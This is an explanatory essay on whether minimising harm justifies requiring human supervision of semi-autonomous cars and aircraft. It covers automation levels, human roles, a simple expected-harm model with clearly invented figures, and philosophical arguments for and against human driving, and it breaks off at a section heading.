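# Harm minimisation as a reason to require human control over semi-autonomous cars and aircraft

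## What is automated in cars and aircraft, and what the human is left to do

Semi-autonomous cars and aircraft do part of the driving or flying themselves while a human supervises or stands ready to take over. The alternative is driverless or pilotless operation, in which nobody on board has that job. Harm minimisation is one of several reasons for requiring a human to keep control. The argument is that fewer people will be killed or injured if a person can steer, stop or redirect the vehicle than if the machine runs alone.

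Whether the argument holds for a particular vehicle depends on what the machine does and what it leaves to the person. A driver using adaptive cruise control, a passenger in a robotaxi and an airline captain at cruising altitude all travel in automated vehicles, but they differ in what they must watch, how quickly they might have to act, and whether they can intervene at all.

### The driving levels

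The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industries. J3016 has six levels, based on the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time. The levels also depend on who performs the "fallback" when the system fails or reaches its limits. The fallback is either to continue driving or to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop in a reasonably safe place.

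| Level | What the system does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake for a moment | Drive | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving, watch the road and correct the system | Adaptive cruise control, such as Toyota's Dynamic Radar Cruise Control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
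| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in limited conditions | Stay able to take over on request, or when something evidently breaks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, on sale from 2022 |
| 4 | Performs the whole task and its own fallback in limited conditions | Nothing; anyone on board is a passenger | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The same, wherever an ordinary driver could drive | Nothing | None exists |

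At Level 2 the driver must watch the road, because the feature will fail to recognise some objects and events even when it works as intended. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must remain "receptive". SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it. If a radar sensor fails, for example, a Level 3 system alerts the person and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while he or she gets ready to take over. The person must also react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, even if the system issues no alert.

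A good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look identical to an average driver, according to guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026). The driver therefore cannot tell from a smooth ride whether he or she still has to watch.

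At Level 4 the system no longer needs a human to take over. If the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a stop. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart for the public, describes this as "system drives, you ride". Systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user demands it, but a Level 4 or 5 system may delay, for instance until it has reached a minimal risk condition, so a passenger who sees danger may not get control in time.

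Manufacturers assign a feature's level according to what they designed it to do. SAE International holds that no complete test could establish the level, and that the level is not a judgement of safety. The human's role is also defined by the design, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver. Any assessment of harm has to include what the driver actually does as well as the assigned role, because a crash depends on the driver's actual behaviour.

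SAE's engineers also discourage the unqualified word "control", which has different meanings in law, engineering and ordinary speech. Two of its senses matter for harm minimisation and need separate names. The ability to direct is a human's real power to change what the system does in time to matter, whether or not anyone uses it. The exercise of control is the use of that power on a particular occasion. The neglectful driver with a working brake pedal still has some ability to direct the car but is not exercising control.

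### The conditions a system is built for

A system's level means little without its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather must handle harder conditions, despite its lower level. Whether cars can drive safely without a human therefore depends on the domain.

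Responsibility for staying inside the domain also depends on the level. Level 3 and 4 systems are supposed to detect their own limits and not operate beyond them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions suit the feature, and may misjudge them and switch it on where it was not meant to work.

The edge of a service area can reflect permission or commercial choice, so it is weak evidence of where the technology would start to fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), Waymo added three South Bay communities in November to a service area of 210 square miles. Its cars still could not carry riders to or from Los Angeles International Airport, and Waymo was discussing access with airport officials.

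### Five human roles around an automated car

The phrase "a human in the loop" can cover any of five jobs, and they offer very different chances of preventing a crash.

The supervising driver of a Level 1 or 2 car watches the road and corrects the system without waiting for an alert. Mukherjee and colleagues say this driver moves from active controller to monitor but keeps legal and moral responsibility for a machine whose workings he or she may not understand. The standby driver of a Level 3 car, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", may attend to other things until an alert or an evident fault calls for a takeover. A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to the human during a trip.

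A test safety driver watches a prototype closely on public roads and intervenes when necessary, even though the finished car may be intended for Level 4, with no human role. Companies treat this as skilled work. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, published *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), which covers selection, training in ordinary driving and in the automated system, and periodic re-evaluation. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers the same role. Buyers of Level 2 cars also supervise, but usually without comparable training, so a good record among test drivers is a poor guide to how the public will perform.

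The other two people work remotely. In remote assistance, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle advice or commands but does not steer or brake it. For example, a car may stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant examines the camera images, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Or the car may meet unannounced roadworks, and the assistant draws a path around them. In both of these examples from SAE, the vehicle detects that it needs help, and it does all the driving before and after. An assistant who gets involved only then cannot save a pedestrian whom the system has failed to detect. The assistant can also introduce an error, such as mistaking a full bag for an empty one.

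In remote driving, a distant human steers and brakes a vehicle in real time. BSI (2023), Britain's national standards body, adopted a definition that also includes watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under this definition, someone in a control room who never touches a steering wheel but watches in order to stop the car is driving it. BSI excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. This is a sensible place to draw the line for harm minimisation, since it separates people whose job is to avert a collision from people whose job is to get a stationary car moving again.

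Remote assistance has become an occupation. In August, AVSC (2026) published guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants, which also covers recurrent and remedial courses and the design of their screens. A taxi with an empty driver's seat may therefore still depend on people for some of its trips.

### An ordinary airline flight

Airliners have had extensive automation for much longer than cars, and they divide the work differently. There are two pilots, a captain and a first officer, and either can fly the aircraft. On each flight, one is the pilot flying, who handles the controls or directs the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who usually works the radio, reads checklists, and watches the instruments and the other pilot. They commonly swap roles on the next flight.

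Before departure, the crew enter the route into a flight management computer. They taxi and take off by hand, then usually engage the autopilot early in the climb. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb, or to follow the stored route, while an automatic throttle controls speed. The autopilot carries out instructions, so when an air traffic controller clears the flight to a new altitude, a pilot normally selects that altitude on a panel. The pilots also choose the way around a thunderstorm and decide whether to divert if a passenger falls ill. On most flights the autopilot does most of the physical flying, and the crew spend the cruise managing and checking it.

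Pilots make most landings by hand, disconnecting the autopilot on the final approach. The exception is autoland, which follows radio signals from the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown, lands the aircraft and, on many airliners, keeps it on the centreline as it slows. Crews use it chiefly in fog or very low cloud, when they could not see enough to land safely by hand. It needs a suitably equipped runway and aircraft, a qualified crew and winds within set limits. During an automatic landing, the pilots still lower the flaps and landing gear, monitor the approach and stand ready to abandon it and climb away.

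The SAE levels fit aircraft poorly because SAE wrote them for motor vehicles on roads. An autopilot in cruise resembles Level 2, in that it controls the motion while people supervise. But pilots often have minutes to deal with a problem, where a driver has a second or two, and they can safely look down at a chart. Autoland also has a supervising crew, as at Level 2, yet some versions can complete the landing after a component fails close to the ground, an ability closer to Level 4.

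The bigger obstacle is the fallback. A car in trouble can usually stop within seconds, and the upper driving levels rely on this. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway or some other place to land, perhaps for hours. In aviation, several people and systems also share the work of looking out for hazards. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, a separate device issues collision warnings and instructions to climb or descend, another warns of high ground, and the pilots look out of the window. Finally, the driving levels include only one driver or standby driver, whereas an airliner has two trained pilots who check each other. Removing one pilot and removing both are different proposals, and neither has a counterpart among the driving levels.

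### Where things stood in late 2026

Driverless taxis were by then an everyday service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reported that Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week. The company reports that its crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023, but this alone does not show how its cars compare with human drivers.

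Most of its competitors were far smaller. Motional, backed by Hyundai, had been carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas since March with a human behind the wheel, and on 2 December it began sending out cars without one. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that the first deployment had fewer than a dozen vehicles and covered the Strip, downtown and shopping districts, but not highways or the airport. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said that remote staff never drive the cars but can give guidance, such as telling a car to avoid a road. The company had logged more than a million autonomous miles in the city. Some of those miles were driven with safety operators aboard, but the company would not disclose how many, so the total does not measure driving without a human.

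The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (March 2026) describes vehicles that reduce or remove the driver's responsibility as generally limited to specific services in select American cities. NHTSA tells consumers that even the highest level of automation they can buy requires their undivided attention. This describes Level 2 and omits Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz has offered in California and Nevada for certain motorway traffic. The advice is still right for nearly every car on the road.

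Level 2 automation is now common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites the Chinese industry ministry's figure of 70.5 per cent for its penetration among passenger vehicles, and reports that safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4 will be compulsory from July 2027. Harm minimisation therefore most often concerns ordinary drivers supervising ordinary cars.

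No comparable change had reached the airlines. American rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airliners, and European Union rules require the same for passenger jets. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting.

### Other reasons for wanting a human in control

Harm minimisation is one of at least five reasons people want human control over automated systems, and it is easy to confuse with the others. Its purpose is safety and precision, with the human there to catch mistakes. A second reason is responsibility and accountability, so that somebody answers for the harm or can at least explain how it came about. A third is morality and dignity, which comes largely from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics object to a machine without moral understanding taking a life, however accurate it may be. A fourth is democratic engagement and consent,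 so that the people a system affects can understand it and contest what it does. A fifth is institutional stability, because a visible human helps to sustain public trust, even if that may not prevent any crashes.

These purposes can require different arrangements for the same robotaxi. A city that wants someone to bear responsibility for every car could require a licensed manager to approve each one before it leaves the depot and to accept liability for the day's trips. Everyone would then know who had to answer for a crash, even if the manager sat in an office with no way to stop a car. But this would do little to protect a pedestrian in a car's path. If the city wants to reduce injuries, it needs someone who can act in time and who prevents more harm than they cause, perhaps a trained safety driver. If the evidence showed that safety drivers made matters worse, this aim would favour having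 nobody on board.

Proposals for "meaningful human control" often combine these aims, since the term usually means that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour can be traced to a responsible person. Proof that a human supervisor prevents no crashes would remove the justification for a requirement based only on harm minimisation, but it would leave the arguments from responsibility or dignity largely unaffected.

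## The argument from expected harm, premise by premise

Harm minimisation justifies a legal requirement for human control only if several separate claims all hold. The argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone who makes, uses or regulates cars and aircraft ought to keep expected harm as low as is reasonable.
2. With current technology, a car or aircraft running alone is too risky.
3. A human with the ability to direct the vehicle could prevent some of the harm.
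4. The human would use that ability often enough, and well enough, to prevent more harm than he or she caused.
5. Therefore, the law should require human control.

Premise 1 is moral, so no crash record could prove or refute it. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and researchers can test them by observing what drivers and pilots do when a system fails. Premise 2 is partly empirical, because researchers can measure how often a machine crashes, and partly moral, because someone must judge what crash rate is "too risky". Two people could agree on every statistic about a robotaxi fleet and still disagree about premise 2, because one would accept a machine as safe as the average driver and the other would want a much safer one.

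Premise 3 concerns whether a person can direct the vehicle, and premise 4 concerns whether they do. A driver who ignores the road may satisfy premise 3 and fail premise 4. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi may see a cyclist that the car has not detected and want to act, but have no means of doing so. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

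Premise 2 matters less than it might seem. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) gives the example of driverless cars that have 15 per cent fewer accidents than ordinary driving, and whose death rate would fall by another 15 per cent with an attentive person on board. The machine alone is already safer than a human driver, yet there seems to be a moral obligation to watch the road. Supervision can therefore be worth requiring even when the unsupervised machine is acceptable. A machine may also be far too dangerous to run alone while its supervisors are very bad at catching its errors. Premise 2 is then true and premise 4 is false, and the right response is to keep the system off the road.

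The conclusion also assumes, though none of the numbered premises states it, that no other reasonable measure would reduce harm further. A manufacturer might instead improve the sensors, or a regulator might confine the vehicle to quiet streets. Supervision also has drawbacks. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that a car whose user must stay alert cannot take a drunk person home or park itself, and that physically impaired, disabled and elderly people could not use it. What counts as "reasonable" in premise 1 must depend partly on such drawbacks, so a small reduction in crashes would not automatically justify the rule.

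### Expected harm and a simple model

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose that a trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a death and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a minor injury, and that a death counts as 1,000 times as bad as a minor injury. The possible death contributes 0.001 and the possible injury 0.0001, so the expected harm is equivalent to 0.0011 minor injuries. The death is a hundred times less likely than the injury but makes up most of the total. Deciding how much worse a death is than an injury is a moral judgement, even though the probabilities are facts.

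The calculation uses probabilities because nobody knows the outcomes at the time of the decision. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin imagine a traveller going from Egypt to South Africa whose well-informed friend recommends flying as safer than sailing. Even if the plane crashes and a colleague arrives safely by boat, the advice was good. Likewise, a city may have been right to allow driverless taxis even if an alert driver would have prevented one of their crashes, and a single rescue by a driver does not show that every car needs one.

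Three quantities are enough for a basic model of supervision. Let f be the rate of harmful failures, which are system errors that would cause a crash if no human acted. Let p be the prevention probability, the chance that the human stops such a failure from becoming a crash. Let w be the rate of harmful interventions, in which a human causes a crash that the system would have avoided. If every crash is equally severe, then:

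Harm without supervision = f

Harm with supervision = f(1 − p) + w

The human prevents fp crashes, misses f(1 − p) and adds w. Supervision reduces harm only if fp is greater than w.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin state the same condition in words. They consider a duty to monitor and intervene legitimate as long as it leads to fewer accidents than purely autonomous driving. They also point out that people may override a system that was in no danger of crashing, so interventions might cause more accidents than they prevent as cars become more sophisticated. In the model, this could happen because fp falls with f, even if the human stays just as vigilant, while w may not fall, since a nervous driver can grab the wheel of an excellent car.

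The prevention probability, p, is also the product of two probabilities that premises 3 and 4 treat separately. The first is the chance that the human could stop the failure in time, and the second is the chance that a human who could stop it does. If a driver could stop nine failures in ten but acts correctly in only half of those, p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Even if better brakes and clearer controls raised the first figure to 1, p would be only 0.5.

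### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They are crashes per million miles at three stages in a car's development, with harmful interventions fixed at 0.1 and ordinary manual driving at 2.

| | Early system | Improved system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures (f) | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Prevention probability (p) | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Crashes the human prevents (fp) | 99 | 8 | 0.1 |
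| Failures the human misses, f(1 − p) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Harmful interventions (w) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total with supervision** | **1.1** | **2.1** | **0.5** |
| Total if driverless | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Manual driving | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The early system is dangerous on its own, but it fails so often that its driver stays alert and catches 99 errors in every 100. With the driver supervising, it crashes about half as often as a person driving manually. The improved system makes only a tenth as many errors, but the supervised crash total rises from 1.1 to 2.1 because the driver now misses 20 per cent of errors instead of 1 per cent. With the mature system, the driver causes as many crashes as he or she prevents, so supervision makes no difference to the total.

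The decline in p is an assumption of the example, but a plausible one, because people tend to stop watching machines that rarely go wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres from 2005 to 2009, and doubt that a user with nothing else to do could keep watching for anything rarer than that.

Whether supervision reduces crashes depends on what it replaces. With the improved system, it cuts crashes from 10 to 2.1 compared with driverless operation, but that is still slightly worse than manual driving. The driver would have to catch more than 81 per cent of failures to beat the manual rate, and catches only 80 per cent. A regulator who asks only whether the car is safer with a human watching will therefore approve the arrangement, but one who asks whether people should use the feature at all will reject it.

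A regulator could misread the mature system's record in a different way. A manufacturer could truthfully report that the system's supervised crash rate is a quarter of the manual rate, but this wouldn't show that the supervisor was useful, because the car would crash just as rarely with nobody in it. To justify requiring a supervisor, the regulator would need to compare the supervised record with that of the same system running alone in the same conditions.

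Airline crews already supervise an autopilot for most of each flight, so the practical comparison in aviation is between two pilots, one pilot and none, rather than between manual and automated flight.

The model assumes that all crashes are equally bad. If the mature system's driver's only mistake is to brake needlessly, causing low-speed bumps a fifth as severe as the machine's own crashes, the driver adds 0.02 units of harm and prevents 0.1, so supervision reduces total harm. If the typical mistake is instead a swerve into oncoming traffic, twice as severe as the average machine crash, the driver adds 0.2 units and supervision increases total harm, even though the number of crashes is the same.

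Total harm also depends on how far people travel. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, cite an estimate that total vehicle mileage could rise by up to 14 per cent if driverless cars carried elderly people, disabled people and others who cannot now drive. At the mature system's rate of 0.5, a 14 per cent increase would raise total harm to the equivalent of a rate of 0.57 over the original distance, still far below the manual figure of 2. But if driverless cars were only slightly safer than human drivers, the extra travel could cancel the reduction in harm.

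### What an unused ability can change

A driver's ability to direct the vehicle doesn't directly prevent crashes if the driver never uses it. In the model, p and w are both zero for a driver who never acts, so the supervised rate equals the driverless rate. But the presence of someone who could take over may still change f by affecting which systems reach the road and how people behave around them.

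The early system in the example would crash 100 times per million miles on its own, so no sensible regulator would allow it on the road without a driver. A rule that accepts a human supervisor as a safeguard would make it possible to sell. If drivers catch 99 failures in 100, that is a benefit, because the system and driver together crash less often than a driver alone. With the improved system, the same rule would put cars on the road that crash more often than the ones they replace. Accepting human control as a safeguard would have helped to cause those extra crashes, even if no driver ever took over wrongly.

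Being able to intervene may also lead people to take more risks. Owners might switch on a motorway feature in heavy rain because they believe they can always take over. Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to start cutting in front of driverless cars once they learn that these cars always give way, while pedestrians may step out because they trust the cars to stop. A visible person at the wheel might discourage this, since nobody could be sure how that person would react. These effects could increase or reduce harm, and a study that counts only successful takeovers will miss them.

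### The control gap

Premise 2 needs a standard for "too risky". Hindriks and Veluwenkamp proposed one in 2023, and *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) restates it. An agent has a control gap when its actual causal influence over what happens is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car cannot do this, but its designers can make it imitate moral control, for instance by having it slow down outside a school at the end of the school day.

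Veluwenkamp and Hindriks connect control to risk by comparing two drivers. The drunk driver is less able to notice what matters and respond in time, so he exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk. The sober driver may also crash, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, but if she was neither negligent nor reckless, she is not to blame, and the risk she posed was acceptable however terrible the result. They generalise that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses morally unacceptable risks to others. They call the gap latent if it has not led to an accident, and even a small fleet with a clean record may have one.

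The acceptable level can differ between kinds of agent. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, who criticise the account, took it to imply that a machine is admissible once it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher, because people forgive certain flaws as part of the human condition, and a machine need not have those flaws. On this view, a robotaxi that missed pedestrians as often as a tired commuter does could still have a control gap.

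However, the account does not include a threshold for acceptable risk. For human drivers, ordinary judgements about negligence give some guidance, since a blameless accident falls within the acceptable range. With a driverless car, blame falls on those whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who have a duty to close control gaps. Whether they met that duty depends on whether the car's risk was acceptable, so judgements about their blame cannot determine what risk is acceptable. Regulators have to set the threshold on other grounds.

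A duty to meet a risk threshold also differs from a duty to minimise harm. Makers meet the first duty once a vehicle's risk is acceptable, because it then has no control gap. Premise 1 goes further, because it supports any additional reduction in risk that is reasonably achievable. Someone who accepted the control gap as the only test would have no reason to put a supervisor in a car whose risk was already acceptable, even if the supervisor would save lives.

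Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap, and only one is meaningful human control, so a gap does not by itself require a human. Meaningful human control takes more than having someone watch, because operators must understand how the machine works and how they can influence it. The second way is to give the machine full moral agency, which is not an option for today's cars. The third is safety engineering, which puts barriers around the machine to prevent accidents or limit the damage. The fourth is social control, which changes the circumstances in which the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

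Suppose that a driverless shuttle often fails to detect pedestrians at night. Its operator could add a trained attendant, fit a better sensor or run it only in daylight. The attendant raises p, while the sensor and the daylight rule lower f. In the worked example, halving the improved system's failures from 10 to 5, with drivers as vigilant as before, would bring the supervised total down from 2.1 to 1.1. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would have the same effect. If improving the sensor is cheaper than making drivers more attentive, harm minimisation favours the sensor.

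### Ceding control to gain it

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci questions whether wanting more control is a reason to keep a human in charge. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, quote his central claim, which he calls paradoxical: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that software is better at controlling things than people are. If a woman wants to reach work without hitting anybody, and her car brakes sooner and more reliably than she does, she is more likely to succeed by letting the car brake, even though she is then less involved in the driving.

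The claim depends on the software being better. The early and improved systems in the worked example are not, and anyone who gave up all control to them would have far more crashes. Di Nucci's argument applies to the mature system, so it is a conditional case for driverless operation that depends on the same facts as premises 2 and 4.

Much of the apparent paradox comes from using "control" to mean both a good chance of a safe arrival and the ability to direct the car. A person who hands over the driving may improve her chance of a safe arrival while losing the ability to change what the car does if it heads towards a cyclist. Although this removes the contradiction, it does not justify requiring human control, because harm minimisation values the ability to direct the car only for its effect on safety. Where the two conflict, anyone who relies on premise 1 has to side with Di Nucci and choose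 safety.

A human command can also create danger. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, discusses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger tells it to stop on a motorway, it may halt in the middle of traffic and cause a major crash. A car that carried on to a safe stopping place would protect the passenger better, even though the passenger would have less control over it.

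A more useful answer to Di Nucci is that people can give up the steering and still keep other kinds of control. Van de Poel and Sand discuss Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it" that something happens. The responsible person must be satisfied that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. The person need not perform the task. For example, an engineer who reviews a robotaxi fleet's near misses every week and withdraws a faulty software update is seeing to it that the cars drive safely.

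Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a system before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which people recalibrate or redesign it to prevent later harm. The engineer's weekly review is systemic. It lowers f for every car in the fleet but cannot help a pedestrian who is in front of one now. A rule that requires human control without specifying which kind could therefore lead to either arrangement, with very different effects on harm.

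### The case for ending human driving

Sparrow and Howard take the moral premise further than most advocates of human control would like. They argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical as long as the vehicles are not safer than human drivers. They also argue that driving should become illegal once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, because a human at the wheel will then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They believe their conclusions extend to other passenger vehicles once driverless versions exist.

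They reason that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others who have not consented. The public already resents risks that are unnecessary for getting around, as its support for drink-driving laws shows. If a car would be safer driving itself, a person who takes the wheel adds a danger that the journey did not require. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) independently reach a similar position in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that, under certain conditions, driving an ordinary car will be wrong in the way that drunk driving is, and a ban on making, selling and buying new ones will be justified. They add that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support compulsory use of autonomous vehicles.

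This objection uses the same moral premise as the argument from expected harm and differs only in the facts it assumes. Defenders of human control who rely on that argument therefore cannot answer the objection by rejecting its moral premise. They can argue that the assumed facts do not hold yet, or will not hold for a particular kind of road or aircraft. If those facts do come to hold, premise 1 will count against human control.

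It is unclear which human drivers the machine must be safer than. A minority of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than most drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine drivers in ten have 1 crash per million miles and the tenth has 11, which makes the average 2. If they all switched to driverless cars with a rate of 1.5, there would be fewer crashes in total, but 90 per cent of them would be in a car that crashes more often than they did when driving themselves.

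Sparrow and Howard say that a consequentialist, who judges a policy by its overall results, would introduce the car as soon as it was safer than the average driver. Someone with a more Kantian outlook, who emphasises what we owe to each individual, might wait until it was safer than most drivers or even the best one. They favour the consequentialist answer for public policy because any transport policy puts somebody at risk, and waiting would endanger many people to spare a few. They also predicted in 2017 that engineers would quickly close the gap between the average and the best driver. Pedestrians strengthen their case, because they cannot choose to meet only careful drivers. A change from 2 to 1.5 therefore reduces pedestrians' risk, whatever it does to the careful drivers themselves. The objection is strongest for people inside the car.

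Another reply appeals to freedom. According to *a duty to use autonomous vehicles*, showing that it is permissible to buy a self-driving car does not come close to showing that people have a duty to buy one. A duty makes every alternative wrong, so it needs a much stronger justification. Sparrow and Howard can answer that nobody has much freedom to endanger strangers needlessly. But they admit that the law has long tolerated avoidable risk, for example by not enforcing lower speed limits. Society evidently still accepts some deaths for the sake of convenience, and it is unclear why driving for pleasure or independence should count for nothing.

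They consider a related objection, that the public has not demanded speed limiters in every car, although these would also save many lives. They answer that drivers see a limiter as a restriction but a self-driving car as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse the self-driving car. That may be a good prediction about politics, but it does not show that refusing the self-driving car is morally worse than refusing the limiter, since both refusals impose an avoidable risk on others.

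Any ban would also have to be gradual, because owners keep their cars for about a decade on average. Sparrow and Howard think it most plausible that governments will either require new vehicles to be driverless, with no manual option, or forbid people to drive manually in cars that can drive themselves. In the meantime, driverless cars would share the road with human drivers, whose behaviour is one of the hardest things for driverless cars to predict. A comparison based on today's mixed traffic may therefore understate how safe an entirely driverless fleet would be.

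Even a complete ban on manual driving would leave open whether passengers should have some way to stop the car. Sparrow and Howard compare a machine with a person who does all the driving, but an emergency button has its own values of p and w. A button that stopped the car at the next safe place might prevent a few crashes and cause almost none, and their comparison does not rule this out.

### What matters besides the amount of harm

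In the mature case, supervised and driverless cars both crash 0.5 times per million miles. If only the amount of harm matters, neither is preferable, but several moral considerations suggest that one is.

One problem with minimising total harm is that different people would suffer. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote, imagines autonomous cars halving the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States. The net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 others killed who would otherwise have lived, and Lin finds this trade troubling. Human supervision also changes who is harmed, because drivers save some people from the machine's errors and injure others by grabbing the wheel.

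Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that what matters morally is each person's risk at the time of the decision. Glued-in windscreens make car users safer, although one may occasionally delay a rescue until it is too late. Fitting them was in the interest even of those who die this way, because nobody could know in advance who they would be. The reply fails if the risk rises for an identifiable group. A driverless car that halved total deaths but hit more wheelchair users than human drivers do would pose this problem, and the total would not show it. Premise 1 therefore needs a condition about how harm is distributed, or at least regulators need to look at the figures for each group separately.

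Some philosophers also object to delegating the decision itself. They argue that a machine cannot recognise a moral consideration as moral, weigh it against others or care about getting the answer right, and that we owe it to one another to leave judgements about whom to harm to agents who can want to do the right thing. This argument gives a reason for human control even where a human would do no better.

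How much this reason counts depends on what the machine is deciding. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has made an error of perception, which moral understanding probably would not have prevented. The reason counts for more when the car must choose between hitting one person and hitting another. Even then, a human driver has less time to think than the people who write the car's rules in advance. With half a second to react, the driver is unlikely to deliberate, so requiring one might not secure the moral judgement that motivated the requirement.

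A driverless car may also make accountability harder. When a person negligently causes a crash, somebody can apologise, pay or be punished, and there is value in putting wrongs right. This difficulty would be a reason to prefer the supervised car if all else were equal, but often it is not, and it would be perverse to accept more deaths so that there was someone to blame for them. Redress for violations of people's rights matters because those rights matter, and preventing the violations protects them better than compensation afterwards.

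Compensation also does not require a culpable driver. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of autonomous vehicles could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all take part in a practice that endangers others. They are much more critical of blaming a supervisor who had no real chance to act. The state would then be falsely and publicly accusing someone of causing a death through inattention, which they call a form of defamation. If premise 4 fails because people cannot react in time, a supervision requirement would do little for safety and would treat the supervisor unjustly.

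### Whether control is worth having for its own sake

All of this assumes that control over a vehicle is valuable only as a means to something else. Nyholm finds some cases where control seems to have value in itself. Many philosophers regard self-control as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity. People also admire a gymnast's command of her body or a violinist's command of the instrument, apart from anything useful it produces. But control over another person is usually bad in itself.

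An automated car is not a person, and Nyholm says that control over systems that are plausibly just tools is typically good for instrumental reasons. But he suggests that people may sometimes act through an AI system, so that its pursuit of their goals extends their own agency. Keeping control of it would then be a form of self-control, and could be valuable in itself. He compares losing control of such a system to getting drunk and then losing control of a car.

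This might apply to someone who chooses a route, decides when to leave and uses the car to carry out her plans. She could do all of that in a vehicle without a steering wheel. The value would depend more on steering for a person who takes pride in driving well, or on flying by hand for an amateur pilot who enjoys the skill. Nyholm also notes that people should moderate their desire for control, since they can become too attached to it.

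Even if skilled driving is good in itself, the benefit goes mainly to the driver, and pedestrians bear part of the risk. The pleasure of driving could justify a good deal of danger on a closed circuit, where everyone present has agreed to be there, but on a public road it has to be weighed against the safety of people who get nothing from it.

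## Whether driverless cars are too risky

Premise 2 in the argument from expected harm is that a car running alone is too risky with current technology. Driverless taxis have covered enough miles on American streets to test this, although most of the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, and one kind of road. Whether the premise is true also depends on how much risk counts as too much.

### Four thresholds

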